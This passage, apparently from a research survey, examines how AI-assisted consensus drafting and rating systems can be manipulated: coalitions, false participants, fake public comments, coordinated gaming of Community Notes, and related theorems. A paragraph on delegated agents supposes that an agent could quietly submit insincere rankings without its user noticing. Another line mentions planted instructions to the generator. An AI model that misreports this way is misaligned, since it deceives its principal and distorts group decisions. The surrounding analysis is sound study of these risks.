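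*Individual versus group strategy-proofness* (Barberà, Berga and Moreno, 2010) gives conditions under which the individual and group requirements coincide. The median of opinions on a line is group strategyproof, as Conitzer and Yokoo (2010) note in *Using Mechanism Design to Prevent False-Name Manipulations*. In the earlier voting-age example, the two people who want an age above the median of 17 can't raise the median by changing their answers together, because their answers are already above it.

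The Habermas Machine is not group strategyproof, because even a single participant can sometimes gain by ranking insincerely. This leaves open what a coalition can do that its members could not do separately.

### Coordinated rankings and critiques

Suppose two people rank three drafts A, B, C, two rank them B, A, C, and one ranks them C, A, B. Draft A beats B by 3 to 2 and C by 4 to 1, so it wins. Neither of the people who prefer B can change this alone, because A beats both rivals whatever one of them submits. But if both move A to the bottom, C beats A by 3 to 2, which creates a cycle, and A and B tie under the Schulze rule. If B is the only draft with a clause they both want, agreeing to hold out for that clause gives them an even chance of getting it.

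Such a plan can backfire, as a lone misreport can, if the allies are wrong about the other ballots, but they know how each other will vote. With four drafts and five participants, someone acting alone faces 331,776 possible combinations of other people's rankings, compared with 13,824 for someone with one ally.

In *Manipulation and Control Complexity of Schulze Voting* (2012), Gaspers and colleagues prove that a coalition that can get its draft to win or tie under the Schulze rule can do so with all members submitting the same ranking. They also find that members must sometimes submit different rankings to make the draft the sole winner.

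Critiques give allies more ways to divide the work. Each participant writes only a paragraph, so a lone critic who attacks four sentences has little room to explain why. Two allies can take two sentences each. They can also attack the same clause, one for its cost and the other for its fairness, giving the generator two seemingly independent reasons to drop it.

But if allies divide the objections, each objection affects only its author's simulated ballot, because the preference predictor reads each critique only alongside its author's opinion. If both allies ask for the same clause in different words, both ballots will probably favour revisions that contain it. Each ally may therefore do best to repeat the shared demand and add a separate complaint. Nobody seems to have tested any of these tactics on a drafting system.

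A coalition of three in a group of five doesn't need false participants at the voting stages, because a draft that all three rank first wins.

### Organising and misreporting

A trade union that agrees on a position before a consultation is also coordinating. Its members don't misreport their views if they believe what they submit, even if their paragraphs are identical.

The example with three clauses is less clear. Each coalition member voted for a clause they didn't want in return for help with two that they did. Unions and political parties do this whenever they agree a list of demands. The three members deceive nobody if they openly present the clauses as a joint position, but they misreport their preferences if each claims to want all three personally.

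A rule that uses only the submitted messages cannot treat the two cases differently, because the same messages always produce the same result, or the same probabilities over results. Giving less weight to opinions that resemble one another would reduce the influence of people who sincerely agree, and a careful coalition would reword its messages to avoid this.

A procedure could do somewhat better by using other evidence, such as how often the same people had acted together before. That would be evidence of coordination, though, and the union also coordinates. Organisers cannot write a rule that rewards sincerity, because they cannot observe it, but they can forbid participants to share critiques during a session or invite organisations to submit views under their own names.

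### False participants

Using false participants lets one person act as a coordinated group without relying on allies to keep an agreement. In the example above, one person holding two of the five seats could bury draft A.

Conitzer and Yokoo call a procedure false-name-proof if nobody ever benefits from taking part under more than one identity. The usual formal definition includes strategyproofness, but several strategyproof rules are not false-name-proof. In a majority vote between two fixed drafts, someone outnumbered two to one can add two false participants and win by 3 to 2. When the median is used, the person who wants a voting age of 21 can raise the result from 17 to 21 by adding four false participants who also choose 21.

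Very few voting rules are false-name-proof. For two options, Conitzer and Yokoo report that the best such rule is to choose an option if every vote is for it and otherwise to toss a coin. If a hundred people want one draft and one person wants the other, each draft has an even chance of being chosen. With more than two options, the best available rule picks two at random, without looking at the votes, and applies the same procedure to those. Even drawing one ballot at random fails, because each extra identity gives a participant another chance of being drawn.

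Any procedure that gives more weight to views with more supporters depends on checking that each participant is a different person. The Schulze rule's independence of clones doesn't help, because it applies to duplicate drafts, not duplicate voters. When a guarantee of fair representation depends on a group's share of all participants, false participants also increase the number of members a real minority needs to qualify.

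In a two-way vote, organisers don't need to check every voter. If draft A leads by 60 votes to 40, they can ask 41 of its supporters to identify themselves. If these are 41 different people, A has won, whoever cast the other votes. If some don't respond, the organisers delete those votes and repeat the process. It is hard to see how a drafting system could save effort in this way, because every participant's paragraph may have shaped the drafts, including paragraphs by people on the losing side. Deleting a false participant's ballot would also not remove their influence on the text, so the organisers would have to generate new drafts.

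Language models make these checks more important. Someone who wanted a thousand false opinions once had to write them all or reuse a few templates that a reader might recognise. Opinions submitted to the Habermas Machine averaged 65 words, so a thousand would come to 65,000 words. A language model can write that much for a few dollars and give each supposed author a different job, tone and set of reasons, which leaves obtaining the identities as the main expense.

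### Fake comments in public consultations

The largest documented case came before such models were widely available. In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) took comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality, the rules that stopped internet providers from blocking or slowing websites. The New York Attorney General's investigation found that nearly 18 million of the more than 22 million comments were fake (Arbel 2021, Associated Press).

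A campaign funded by the broadband industry accounted for about 8.5 million of the fake comments sent to the FCC on net neutrality. These comments used real people's names and personal information without their consent, according to Law & Crime's *The FCC Received 22 Million Comments*. Today's General Counsel's *AG Report* (2021) states that the companies paid more than $4 million to the firms that supplied the comments. That is roughly 50 cents per comment. The investigators found no evidence that the internet providers knew of the fraud. The Daily Beast's *The FCC Got 22 Million Comments on Net Neutrality* reports that fake comments came from both sides and that a single college student apparently submitted about 7.7 million.

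Like an open drafting system, the consultation accepted free text from people without reliably identifying them. But the FCC did not have to follow the balance of comments, and its chairman already favoured repeal, so the fake comments may have made little difference. If the same comments had been used to draft a consensus statement, about four-fifths of the input would have been fake.

In June 2025 the board of the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air quality in much of Southern California, voted 7 to 5 against a proposal to phase out gas-powered appliances. It had received more than 20,000 comments opposing the plan, which an agency spokesperson told Canary Media was unusually high. A *Los Angeles Times* investigation, republished by Government Technology, found that the comments came from CiviClick, which calls itself an "AI-powered grassroots advocacy platform".

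When agency staff contacted a sample of the supposed authors, at least three said they had not written to the agency (CleanTechnica, 2026). Three denials are not enough to show how many of the 20,000 comments were sent without consent. Some people may have been happy for the platform to write on their behalf, which is closer to organising than to fraud. Still, the comments could have mattered, since one changed vote would have tied the board.

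### Faking agreement between opponents

Community Notes, a fact-checking system on the social network X, has more in common with a drafting system, because it looks for text that people on different sides accept. Users write short notes about misleading posts, and other users rate them. The algorithm models user u's rating of note n as

μ + i_u + i_n + f_u f_n.

Here μ is the average tendency to rate notes as helpful, i_u is the rater's leniency, and f_u and f_n are the positions of the rater and the note on a scale that usually corresponds to political orientation. i_n measures how helpful people across that scale find the note, and X publishes a note only if i_n exceeds a threshold of about 0.40. The model attributes support from only one side mostly to f_u f_n, so that support raises i_n only slightly.

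Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Gaming Consensus*, show how a coordinated group could fake agreement between the sides. The algorithm works out raters' positions from their past ratings, so the group can have some accounts rate notes as left-wing users would and others as right-wing users would, then have them all rate the target note as helpful. In a simulation using X's public data, 100 accounts reached positions from −0.4 to 0.4 after rating 100 notes each. With accounts in that range, fewer than ten ratings would have pushed 7% of notes with below-median scores over the threshold. The paper's headline figure of 10.7% assumes more extreme positions than the simulated accounts reached.

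Selvam and colleagues put the cost at about $30.50 per note, made up of $30 to maintain ten accounts for a month and 50 cents for the time spent rating. They also found that a "not helpful" rating can raise a note's score. This can happen when all the note's supporters are on one side and a more extreme account on the same side gives it that rating, because the algorithm then infers that support increases towards the centre.

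Coordinated raters can also suppress notes. In *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025) ran X's algorithm on simulated ratings and found that a coordinated minority of 5–20% of raters could block helpful notes it targeted. Even without coordinating, saboteurs who marked down every note they thought helpful blocked all the helpful notes once they made up about 12% of raters. X's algorithm removes raters who often disagree with the consensus, but the saboteurs had already shifted the consensus.

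Both studies simulated campaigns rather than examining real ones, and Selvam and colleagues tested only the core of the algorithm. Four of that paper's seven authors work on Community Notes at xAI. As a further defence, X has since begun recalculating each note's score using only ratings it requested, and it doesn't publish the note if the two scores differ too much. If X asked a random 1% of users, an attacker would need about a hundred times as many accounts.

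Community Notes selects from texts that people have already written, so these attacks cannot change the wording of a note. A drafting system may also be easier to fool, because the Habermas Machine infers a participant's position from a paragraph or two, whereas the simulated accounts each rated 100 notes to acquire a political position. Three false participants could pose as a supporter, an opponent and an undecided voter, and all ask for the same clause. The Schulze rule gives no extra weight to support from different sides, but the generator might well treat the clause as common ground.

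### When AI agents take part

On Habermolt, AI agents deliberate for their users. The user supplies the views, but the agent can decide which deliberations to join and what to say. An agent that accidentally misrepresents its user's view still makes the group statement less accurate, even though the agent is not a false participant and the user has not misreported.

Low and colleagues found that opinions written by agents without consulting their users were more alike (average similarity 0.745, where 1 is the maximum) than opinions written after an interview on the topic (0.649), although only 33 opinions came from interviews. In one deliberation, 36 of 54 opinions opened with the same phrase. Agents that people ran on their own software produced equally similar opinions (0.747). Low and colleagues suspect that the language models' default views on a topic are replacing what the agents know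 about their users. If so, agents acting for strangers could behave like a coalition even though nobody organised them, and a check for suspiciously similar opinions would flag their honest users.

Delegation also makes the Schulze rule easier to manipulate. The main obstacle is not knowing how other people voted, and Habermolt weakens it by displaying how agents have ranked the drafts. An agent told to get the best result for its user could quickly calculate whether a false ranking would help, and a user who never checked might not find out that the agent had submitted one.

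AI agents can dominate a group without being told to. In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) had people and AI agents describe an abstract shape to one another in random pairs over 40 rounds. When agents made up a third of the group, they contributed 60.7% of the words in the final descriptions. When they made up three-quarters, the ideas behind the descriptions came entirely from them. The agents started out with similar descriptions and changed them less than people changed theirs. Nobody has a stake in how a group describes a shape, so people might resist more on a subject they care about.

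### Small random groups and open participation

Suppose 1% of a population belongs to an organised faction. If organisers choose five people at random, the faction has about a one in a thousand chance of getting two or more seats, and those members would still have to find each other. But even a single member who gets in contributes a fifth of the opinions and ballots.

In an open vote, a single participant has almost no influence, but a coordinated faction could have a great deal. Mossel, Procaccia and Rácz (2012), in *A Smooth Transition from Powerlessness to Absolute Power*, study elections in which people's rankings are independent draws from the same distribution and every option has a real chance of winning. Under almost all common voting rules, a coalition much smaller than the square root of the number of voters can hardly ever change the result, while one much larger can nearly always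 elect whichever option it likes. With a million voters, the square root is 1,000, so a faction of 10,000 could be large enough to choose the winner.

Real opinions are not independent in this way, and a coalition needs a fixed share of the vote to overturn one draft's large lead. But an open process may also let a faction add false participants. Selvam and colleagues estimate that an account on X costs $3 a month. At that price, 10,000 false participants would cost $30,000 a month.

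Organisers who draw a small sample from an electoral register can check every participant's identity, and outsiders cannot add themselves to the sample. Outsiders who find out who was selected can still approach those people. In a group of five, they would need to win over only three to decide every majority vote.

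## What generative social choice guarantees and what it leaves out

Generative social choice procedures give outnumbered participants guarantees that a coordinated majority cannot take away. These guarantees cover every text the system could write, not just a short list of drafts, but they do not ensure that honesty is every participant's best choice.

### Proof first, language model second

Nobody can prove a theorem about what a large language model will write. *Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) therefore assumes that the model gives perfect answers to certain kinds of question, called queries, and proves that a procedure built on those answers treats groups fairly. It then tests how close a real model comes to perfect answers.

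Generative social choice uses two main kinds of query. A discriminative query predicts how highly a given participant would rate a given statement, roughly as the preference predictor in the Habermas Machine does. A generative query produces a new statement. In the version by Fish and colleagues, the query specifies a group and a number r, and the model must find the statement whose r-th highest rating within the group is as high as possible. The statement therefore needs to please only one member when r is 1, but even the least satisfied member when r is the size of the group.

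This method's proofs stay valid as models improve. But they assume the model answers perfectly, so they don't apply if a participant can distort its answers.

### Balanced justified representation

Fish and colleagues don't look for a single group statement. Their procedure returns a slate of k statements, each meant to express the whole viewpoint of an equal share of the n participants. The slate satisfies balanced justified representation if there is a way to assign each participant one statement, with n/k participants per statement (rounded up or down), that ignores no group. An assignment ignores a group if all of these hold:

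- The group has at least n/k members.
- Some possible statement would get a rating of at least θ from every member.
- Every member rates their assigned statement below θ.

With 100 participants and five statements, a group needs 20 members to qualify. The equal shares matter because a slate can include every view and still misrepresent how many people hold each one. If 90% of participants hold one view and 10% hold the opposite, a slate with one statement for each makes opinion look evenly split.

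The procedure builds the slate one statement at a time. With 100 participants, it selects the statement whose 20th-highest rating is as high as possible. It assigns that statement to the 20 people who rate it highest, then repeats the process with the remaining 80.

The proof starts with any 20 people who would all rate some statement at 5 or more. At the start of the round in which the first of them is assigned a statement, all 20 are still waiting, so a statement with a 20th-highest rating of at least 5 is available. The procedure chooses one at least as good, so everyone who receives it, including that first person, rates it at 5 or more. The guarantee requires only one satisfied member, and the other 19 may get statements they dislike.

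To test the queries, Fish and colleagues used a survey in which 100 US residents wrote about abortion policy and rated five example statements from 0 to 6. GPT-4o's predictions of ratings it had not been given were off by 0.93 points on average. When two ratings differed, it correctly predicted which was higher 86.7% of the time. Generated statements were harder to check because the participants never saw them, so Fish and colleagues used the model's predicted ratings instead. Judged by the predicted rating of the least satisfied member of a small group, the best of four generated statements beat the statements written by all four members 79% of the time.

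A fresh sample of 100 people then rated the final slate of five statements. Each statement was assigned to 20 people, and 84 of the 100 felt that theirs captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally". The figure was 78 for a slate that GPT-4o wrote in one step from all the survey responses, so the procedure improved only modestly on the model alone. Fish and colleagues also looked for ignored groups by testing each slate against the statements on the other. The largest dissatisfied group had five members for their slate and nine for the one-step slate, both well short of 20. But the search covered only a handful of alternative statements, and none of the participants had any obvious reason to lie.

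### When the answers are only roughly right

In a sequel with the same main title, *Generative Social Choice*, Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025) drop the assumption of perfect answers and replace the fixed number of statements with a budget of words. Like-minded groups can claim words in proportion to their size. With 100 participants and 100 words, a group of 22 can claim a statement of up to 22 words.

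Their theorem allows for four kinds of error:

- Predicted ratings may be wrong by up to β points in either direction.
- A generated statement may attract only a fraction γ of the supporters that the best one would.
- Those supporters may rate it up to δ points lower.
- The generator may consider only texts up to a fraction μ of the permitted length. (GPT-4o tended to write less than it was allowed to.)

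With these errors, a group is still protected if it is at least 1/(γμ) times as large as the exact version requires and its members' ratings fall short by more than 2β + δ points. If γ is 0.8 and μ is 0.9, the factor is about 1.39, so a group needs about 28% of the participants to claim 20% of the words. Boehmer and colleagues prove that no procedure can improve on the 2β + δ.

β is the largest error for any participant and any statement, so an average error of 0.93 doesn't show that the theorem protects anyone. On a seven-point scale, a single prediction that is off by three points makes 2β equal to 6, the full length of the scale, and the guarantee then rules out nothing. In simulations with artificial errors, the procedures did much better than this worst case.

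Boehmer and colleagues also built a working system, PROSE, and ran it on patients' reviews of medicines and on residents' suggestions for improving Bowling Green, Kentucky. They couldn't ask the original writers to rate the results, so GPT-4o rated the statements on the writers' behalf, using a different and more expensive prompt from the one inside PROSE. By these ratings, PROSE beat four simpler methods on all four datasets. Even so, between 5% and 19% of the alternative statements they sampled revealed an ignored group. The two prompts were meant to estimate the same people's preferences, but their ratings correlated only weakly, so at least one set of ratings must often be wrong.

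### The proportional veto core

For a single group statement, Chooi and colleagues use a different guarantee, the proportional veto core, which Moulin introduced in 1981. It lets a group of participants rule out a share of the drafts roughly equal to its share of all participants.

Suppose the generator draws drafts from a fixed distribution D, and write D(S) for the probability that a draft belongs to a set S. A group T blocks draft x if every member prefers every draft in some set S to x, and

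D(S) > 1 − |T|/n + ε,

where |T| is the size of the group and ε is a small tolerance. The core consists of all the drafts that no group blocks. Suppose ε is 0, and 30 participants out of 100 all prefer the same 75% of drafts to x. They block x, because 75% is more than 70%. It makes no difference if the other 70 participants all rank x first, although the Schulze rule would then elect it.

With a fixed list of m drafts, t of the n participants can together rule out ⌈mt/n⌉ − 1 drafts, where the brackets mean rounding up. *Computing the proportional veto core* (Ianovski and Kondratev, 2020) gives this formula and a fast way to find the core. With five participants, two allies can rule out one of four drafts. A participant acting alone can't rule out any of four drafts, but can rule out three of sixteen.

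Chooi and colleagues also give a simple algorithm for finding a statement in the core. It draws a large pool of drafts, picks a participant at random, removes whichever draft that person likes least, and repeats until one is left. They prove that the survivor is in the core, up to the tolerance ε, with probability at least 1 − q if the number of drafts is

(8/ε²) × ln[(32/(ε²q)) × ln(32/(ε²q))].

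This number doesn't depend on how many participants there are, but it is large. For ε = 0.1 and q = 0.05, it is about 10,800 drafts, and nearly every draft requires asking a participant a question. In practice, a preference predictor would have to answer most of these questions.

In simulations, far fewer drafts were enough. Chooi and colleagues used a language model to simulate 100 voters and write a statement for each, then applied several voting rules to only 20 of the voters and 20 of the statements. They scored each chosen statement by the smallest ε that would put it in the core for all 100 voters, so lower is better. A rule designed to pick from the core averaged 0.0014 or less on each of six topics, compared with 0.003 to 0.011 for the Schulze rule. The difference is consistent but small in absolute terms. Even a statement chosen at random averaged about 0.01 or less on five of the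 topics. On abortion it averaged 0.06, so the choice of rule matters more on a question that divides people deeply.

### The ex-ante core

*Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* offers a guarantee for lotteries over texts. A language model prompted with a participant's opinion represents that participant, and the value of a text to them is the probability that their model would write it. Let U_i(p) be participant i's expected value from a lottery p. The lottery is in the ex-ante core if there is no group S and alternative lottery p′ for which

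(|S|/n) × U_i(p′) ≥ U_i(p)

for every member i of S, with a strict inequality for at least one. In other words, no group would do better by taking its proportional share of the probability and spending it as it liked.

Suppose two of three participants want text x, the third wants text y, and neither side values the other's text. Choosing x for certain is not in the core, because the third participant would prefer a one-third chance of y. A lottery that picks x with probability 2/3 and y with probability 1/3 is in the core. One way to find such a lottery is to maximise Nash welfare, the product of everyone's expected values. Here the product is p²(1 − p), where p is the probability of x, and it is largest at p = 2/3.

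Unlike drawing a ballot at random, maximising Nash welfare can find a compromise. In the earlier example, where five participants have separate favourites and a shared compromise, it selects the compromise with certainty.

The method converts the lottery into probabilities for each successive token (a word or piece of a word). This requires a list of every text under consideration, and just two options for each of 50 tokens give more than 10¹⁵ texts. The test of the core property used artificial participants and four-token texts with three options for each token, which gives 81 texts. For longer texts, the method can choose whole blocks of tokens, but the guarantee then covers only the texts those blocks can form.

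The guarantee also applies only before the draw. Afterwards everyone gets the same text, which most of them may dislike. The paper recommends using the output to inform a discussion rather than treating it as a binding decision.

### A guarantee is not strategyproofness

None of these four papers presents a strategyproofness result in its main text. Fish and colleagues warn that malicious participants could plant instructions to the model, and Boehmer and colleagues list the same risk. Neither paper analyses what happens when a participant misstates their views.

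These guarantees do not make honesty the best choice. Suppose participant 1 ranks three drafts a, b, c from best to worst, and participant 2 ranks them b, a, c. Each vetoes one draft, and participant 1 goes first. If both are sincere, participant 1 vetoes c, participant 2 vetoes a, and b wins. But if participant 1 vetoes b instead, participant 2 vetoes c, and participant 1's favorite, a, wins.

Both a and b lie in the core of the true preferences, because each participant can rule out one draft and neither ranks a or b last. The guarantee excludes c but does not determine which of the other two should win, so the participants can still compete over that choice.

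A different rule for choosing between a and b would not help. If participant 1 submits the false ranking a, c, b, participant 1 alone blocks b, leaving a as the only draft in the reported core. Participant 2 can likewise block a by submitting b, c, a. Whichever draft a rule selects when both are honest, the participant who wanted the other one can gain by lying. If the rule tosses a coin, either can. So no rule that always selects from the veto core is strategyproof, even with two participants and three drafts.

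Larger groups often have a similar choice to compete over. Ianovski and Kondratev found that when five voters ranked four candidates at random, the core contained 47% of the candidates on average. They also give a fast method for checking whether a voter who judges the core by its worst candidate can misreport to get a core whose worst candidate is better.

The random-veto algorithm of Chooi and colleagues gives participants in the example the same reason to lie. If the pool consists of these three drafts and both participants are honest, a and b each win half the time. If participant 1 submits the ranking a, c, b and participant 2 stays honest, a wins 75% of the time. But if both submit their false rankings, c wins half the time, even though it is both participants' last choice and lies outside the core of their true preferences.

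### Veto power in equilibrium

Manipulation need not ruin the result if everyone is equally good at it. Ianovski and Kondratev summarise work by Bezalel Peleg and Moulin from 1978 to 1982 on voting by veto, in which participants take turns to strike out an option. Although honest voting itself may not be an equilibrium, Peleg and Moulin linked the outcome it produces to a strong equilibrium, in which no group can make all its members better off by changing their votes together. Moulin also linked this outcome to the behaviour of voters who guard against the worst case.

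In the two-person example, a false ballot can support the sincere outcome. Suppose both participants submit full rankings in advance, participant 1's veto still counts first, and participant 2 submits the false ranking b, c, a. This ranking deters participant 1 from vetoing b, because participant 2's ballot would then veto a and leave c, the worst result for both. Participant 1 therefore does best to veto c, and b wins, as it would if both were honest.

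The threat works only if participant 1 expects it and participant 2 cannot withdraw it. If they cast their vetoes openly, one at a time, participant 2 would have no reason to eliminate a once b was gone, so participant 1 could safely veto b. Whether they reach the sincere outcome therefore depends on the rules as well as on their skill.

An equilibrium of this kind is hard to reach in an AI drafting system, because participants often know little about each other's preferences. They are more likely to end up in the case where both lie and c wins half the time. The results by Peleg and Moulin also apply to a fixed set of options, whereas a misreport to an AI drafting system can change the drafts themselves.

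### Free riding on a slate

A participant can also gain by hiding their support for a statement that others would support anyway. Suppose four participants are choosing a slate of two statements by the procedure of Fish and colleagues, so each statement goes to two people. Only three statements, p, q and s, are worth considering, and the true ratings are:

| Participant | p | q | s |
|---|---|---|---|
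| 1 | 5 | 6 | 0 |
| 2 | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 4 | 3 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

If everyone is honest, the procedure starts with p, whose second-highest rating is 5, and assigns it to participants 1 and 2. It then assigns s to participants 3 and 4. But participant 1 prefers q and can get it by pretending to rate p at 0. The procedure then chooses q first and assigns it to participants 1 and 3, and participants 2 and 4 get s. Participant 1's rating for the statement they are assigned rises from 5 to 6, and participant 2's falls from 5 to 1.

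The same tactic works against the Nash lottery. Suppose one participant values text x at 1 and y at 0.5, while another values y at 1 and x at 0. If both report honestly, the lottery selects y for certain, which is worth 0.5 to the first participant. If the first participant instead writes as though y were worthless, the lottery gives each text a 50% chance, and that participant's expected value rises to 0.75.

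*Proportionality and Strategyproofness in Multiwinner Elections* (Peters, 2021, revised from a 2018 paper) shows that free riding is hard to avoid when voters elect a committee of k members by approving candidates. One well-known rule, proportional approval voting, gives each voter 1 point for the first committee member they approve, 1/2 for the second, 1/3 for the third and so on. The committee with the most points wins. In an election for three seats, if three voters approve a, b and c and two approve a, b and d, the committee of a, b and c wins by 8.5 points to about 8.17 for a, b and d. But if one of d's two supporters pretends to approve only d, the committee of a, b and d wins by about 7.33 to 7, and that voter gets three members they approve of instead of two.

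Peters proves that no rule can meet all three of these modest requirements when there are at least three seats and the number of voters is a multiple of the number of seats:

- If at least n/k voters approve one candidate and nobody else, and no other voter approves that candidate, the rule elects the candidate.
- No voter can gain an additional approved member, while keeping those they already had, by leaving candidates off their ballot.
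- The rule elects nobody whom no voter approves.

Peters added the last requirement after other researchers found a gap in the original proof. A computer search settled a small case, and Peters extended the result to larger cases by hand.

Unlike a committee, a slate can include the same statement twice. Delemazure, Demeulemeester and colleagues (2022), in *Strategyproofness and Proportionality in Party-Approval Multiwinner Elections*, show that allowing repeats doesn't remove the conflict between strategyproofness and proportionality. When n voters fill k seats, with k at least three, more than k options, and n divisible by 2k, no rule that treats voters alike can both be strategyproof and guarantee a seat to any option that is the sole choice of at least n/k voters. Balanced justified representation includes that guarantee when participants can only approve or disapprove, so the conflict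 also applies to slates, provided each participant wants the slate to include as many statements they approve of as possible.

But Fish and colleagues assume that people want one statement that expresses their view well, which could remove the reason to misreport. Delemazure and colleagues study a rule called Chamberlin–Courant approval voting, which picks the committee that gives the most voters at least one approved member. Under this rule, a voter with no approved member cannot get one by lying, so anyone who cares only about getting one approved statement would have no reason to misreport. This result depends on yes-or-no approval. In the four-person example, participant 1 lied to move from a good statement to a slightly better one, a difference that an approval ballot cannot record.

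### What a sincere group keeps

All three guarantees give honest groups some protection against strategic participants, because each sets conditions only on the preferences of a group's own members, the group's size and the range of possible texts. Whether 30 participants out of 100 block draft x does not depend on how the other 70 rank the drafts. If the 30 block x and report honestly, a procedure that always selects from the reported core cannot return x, even if the others coordinate to get it. Similarly, 20 honest people who share a view cannot all end up with statements they rate below the one they share, and an honest group could not do better with its own share of the Nash lottery.

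The protection guarantees only a minimum. In the example of voting by veto, participant 2 loses their favourite draft because participant 1 lies, but an honest participant 2 never has to accept c. On the four-person slate, participants 3 and 4 are honest and would both rate s at 3. Whatever the others report, at least one of these two must get a statement they rate at 3 or more.

Participant 2 has no such protection in that example, because the only other person who rated p highly, participant 1, lied about it. A group can rely on its guarantee only if enough of its members are honest, and members who submit their views privately cannot check on one another.

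A group might still do better by lying, but the risks depend on what the others do. If it is honest, it gets the minimum whatever they do. This gives cautious participants a reason to be sincere that they don't have under the Schulze rule.

### How the protection can fail

A guarantee about preferences helps only if the system knows what people prefer. If a model misreads an honest group's opinions, that group is in the same position as one that misreported its opinions.

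Other participants can't cause such a misreading if the predictor considers one person's text at a time, but they may be able to interfere with the generator. In the experiments by Fish and colleagues, the generator wrote statements for clusters of up to 20 people from summaries of what they had written. An instruction planted by one member could spoil the statement for the whole cluster if it survived the summarising. The theorem does not cover this because it assumes the generator always finds the best statement.

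For important decisions, Fish and colleagues suggest that participants vote on one another's statements as well as on the slate, and that the organisers adopt the slate only if none of those statements reveals an ignored group. This would catch many of the model's mistakes but also give participants a new opportunity to misreport. With 100 participants and five statements, any 20 people could block a slate by giving one alternative the top rating and marking down the statements they had received.

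The veto core also depends on a distribution of drafts that participants can't shift. In the example above, 30 participants block x because they prefer 75% of the drafts to it. Suppose other participants exaggerate their opinions, and the generator responds by writing more drafts that the 30 like less than x. If the share they prefer to x falls to 65%, they can no longer block it, even though their views and reports haven't changed. The Habermas Machine is open to this because its generator works from everyone's opinions. Chooi and colleagues suggest drawing voters at random and having a model write from each one's perspective, but a voter who misreports could affect that distribution too.

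Organisers could prevent such shifts by having a model write the drafts from the question alone, but the model might then know too little about the participants to find common ground. In simulations by Chooi and colleagues with only conservative voters, a statement on abortion that a model wrote without any information about the voters needed an average tolerance of 0.28 to enter the core, compared with 0.18 for a statement picked at random from those written for the voters.

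All three guarantees also depend on an accurate count of the participants. With 100 participants and five statements, a group of 22 exceeds the threshold of 20 for balanced justified representation. If someone adds 25 false participants, the threshold rises to 25 and the group loses its guarantee. Under the other two guarantees, the group would lose only part of its power. In the version with a 100-word budget, the longest statement it could claim would fall from 22 words to 17. To block a draft, the group's members would have to prefer more than 82.4% of the possible drafts to it, up from 78%, and their share of the lottery would fall from 22% to 17.6%.

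## Designs that reduce the gain from misreporting

The guarantees of generative social choice protect honest groups, but individual participants still have reasons to lie. Designers can try to remove or weaken those reasons. Most ways of doing so lead to a result that suits the group less well, and hardly anyone has tried them on a system that drafts text.

### The price of full strategyproofness

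The clearest measure of this drawback comes from a related problem, training a model on human feedback. Several raters compare pairs of the model's outputs, and the developers use the comparisons to estimate how much each rater values different features of an output. The developers can then train the model to produce whatever has the highest total value across the raters. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, under this approach, a rater can sometimes gain by misreporting their preferences.

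Their example has two raters and two features. One rater values only feature 1 and the other values only feature 2. Output a has half a unit of each feature, while output b has three-quarters of a unit of feature 1 and none of feature 2. If both raters are honest, output a wins with a total of 1 against 0.75, and the rater who values feature 1 gets 0.5. If that rater answers as though they disliked feature 2 as strongly as they value feature 1, the estimated total for output a falls to 0.5. Output b then wins, and the rater gets 0.75.

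The group loses a quarter of its total value here, but Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, a single strategic rater can bring the total close to zero when a nearly perfect result was available.

Full strategyproofness also severely limits the total value a method can guarantee. With k raters, the guarantee can't exceed 1/k of the best achievable total, which is 20% for five raters and 1% for a hundred. The proof relies on the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which implies that a strategyproof method must either follow one fixed rater or choose between two fixed outputs. Suppose the method follows a rater who values output a at 1 and output b at 0.99, while four others value a at 0 and b at 1. The model produces a, for a total of 1 instead of 4.99. Choosing between two fixed outputs can be even worse, since both may be nearly worthless to everyone.

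These figures are limits on what a method can guarantee, and they don't predict what will usually happen. If the raters mostly agree, following one of them makes the result only slightly worse.

### Taking the median of estimated preferences

Kleine Buening and colleagues propose a method that is only approximately strategyproof. It estimates how much weight each rater puts on each feature, with a margin of error, using only that rater's own comparisons. It then takes the median weight for each feature. Because the estimates are uncertain, many medians are possible, so the method scores each possible version of the model using the medians least favourable to it and picks the version with the highest score.

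The median discourages exaggeration here for much the same reason as it does with opinions on a line. If the estimates were perfect and the number of raters were odd, the model would maximize a feature when most raters liked it and minimize it when most disliked it, so a rater would gain nothing by claiming to like it ten times as much as they do.

Real estimates contain errors, which a rater might exploit. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the gain from misreporting is no more than a constant times

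κ × √[(d + log(k/δ))/n],

where d is the number of features and n is the number of comparisons each rater makes. κ is larger when the comparisons cover the model's possible behaviour poorly. Making four times as many comparisons roughly halves the limit.

The resulting model falls short of the best achievable average value by an amount that depends on √(d/k) + k√(d/n), ignoring constants and logarithms. Adding raters shrinks the first term but increases the second. With four times as many raters, each would have to make sixteen times as many comparisons to keep the second term the same.

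The method also relies on the strong assumptions that an output's value is a weighted sum of known features and that the model can combine any level of one feature with any level of another. The second assumption fails if, say, the features are brevity and detail, because a text can't be both very brief and very detailed. The result about average value also requires the median weights to be close to the average weights. In the earlier example, three people barely support a proposal, at 0.1, and two strongly oppose it, at −0.9, so the median favours the proposal but the average doesn't.

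Kleine Buening and colleagues support the method with proofs rather than experiments on text. The method would suit a drafting system poorly because participants provide so little data. A participant who ranks four drafts twice and then chooses between two winners provides 13 pairwise comparisons (n). Even with 15 features (d), √(d/n) is above 1.

*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) describes another training method that raters can manipulate, but it limits how much they can gain by doing so. Under it, each group of raters does best to name its true favourite. The result assumes that a group cares only about how often the model produces that favourite, so it doesn't cover people who would welcome a compromise.

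### Following one participant at random

Once the drafts are fixed, organisers can make the ranking stage strategyproof by drawing one participant at random and publishing that person's favourite draft. But participants can still exaggerate their opinions earlier in the process to change which drafts are written. Organisers could prevent this by having the generator write from the chosen person's opinion alone, but the result would hardly be a group statement.

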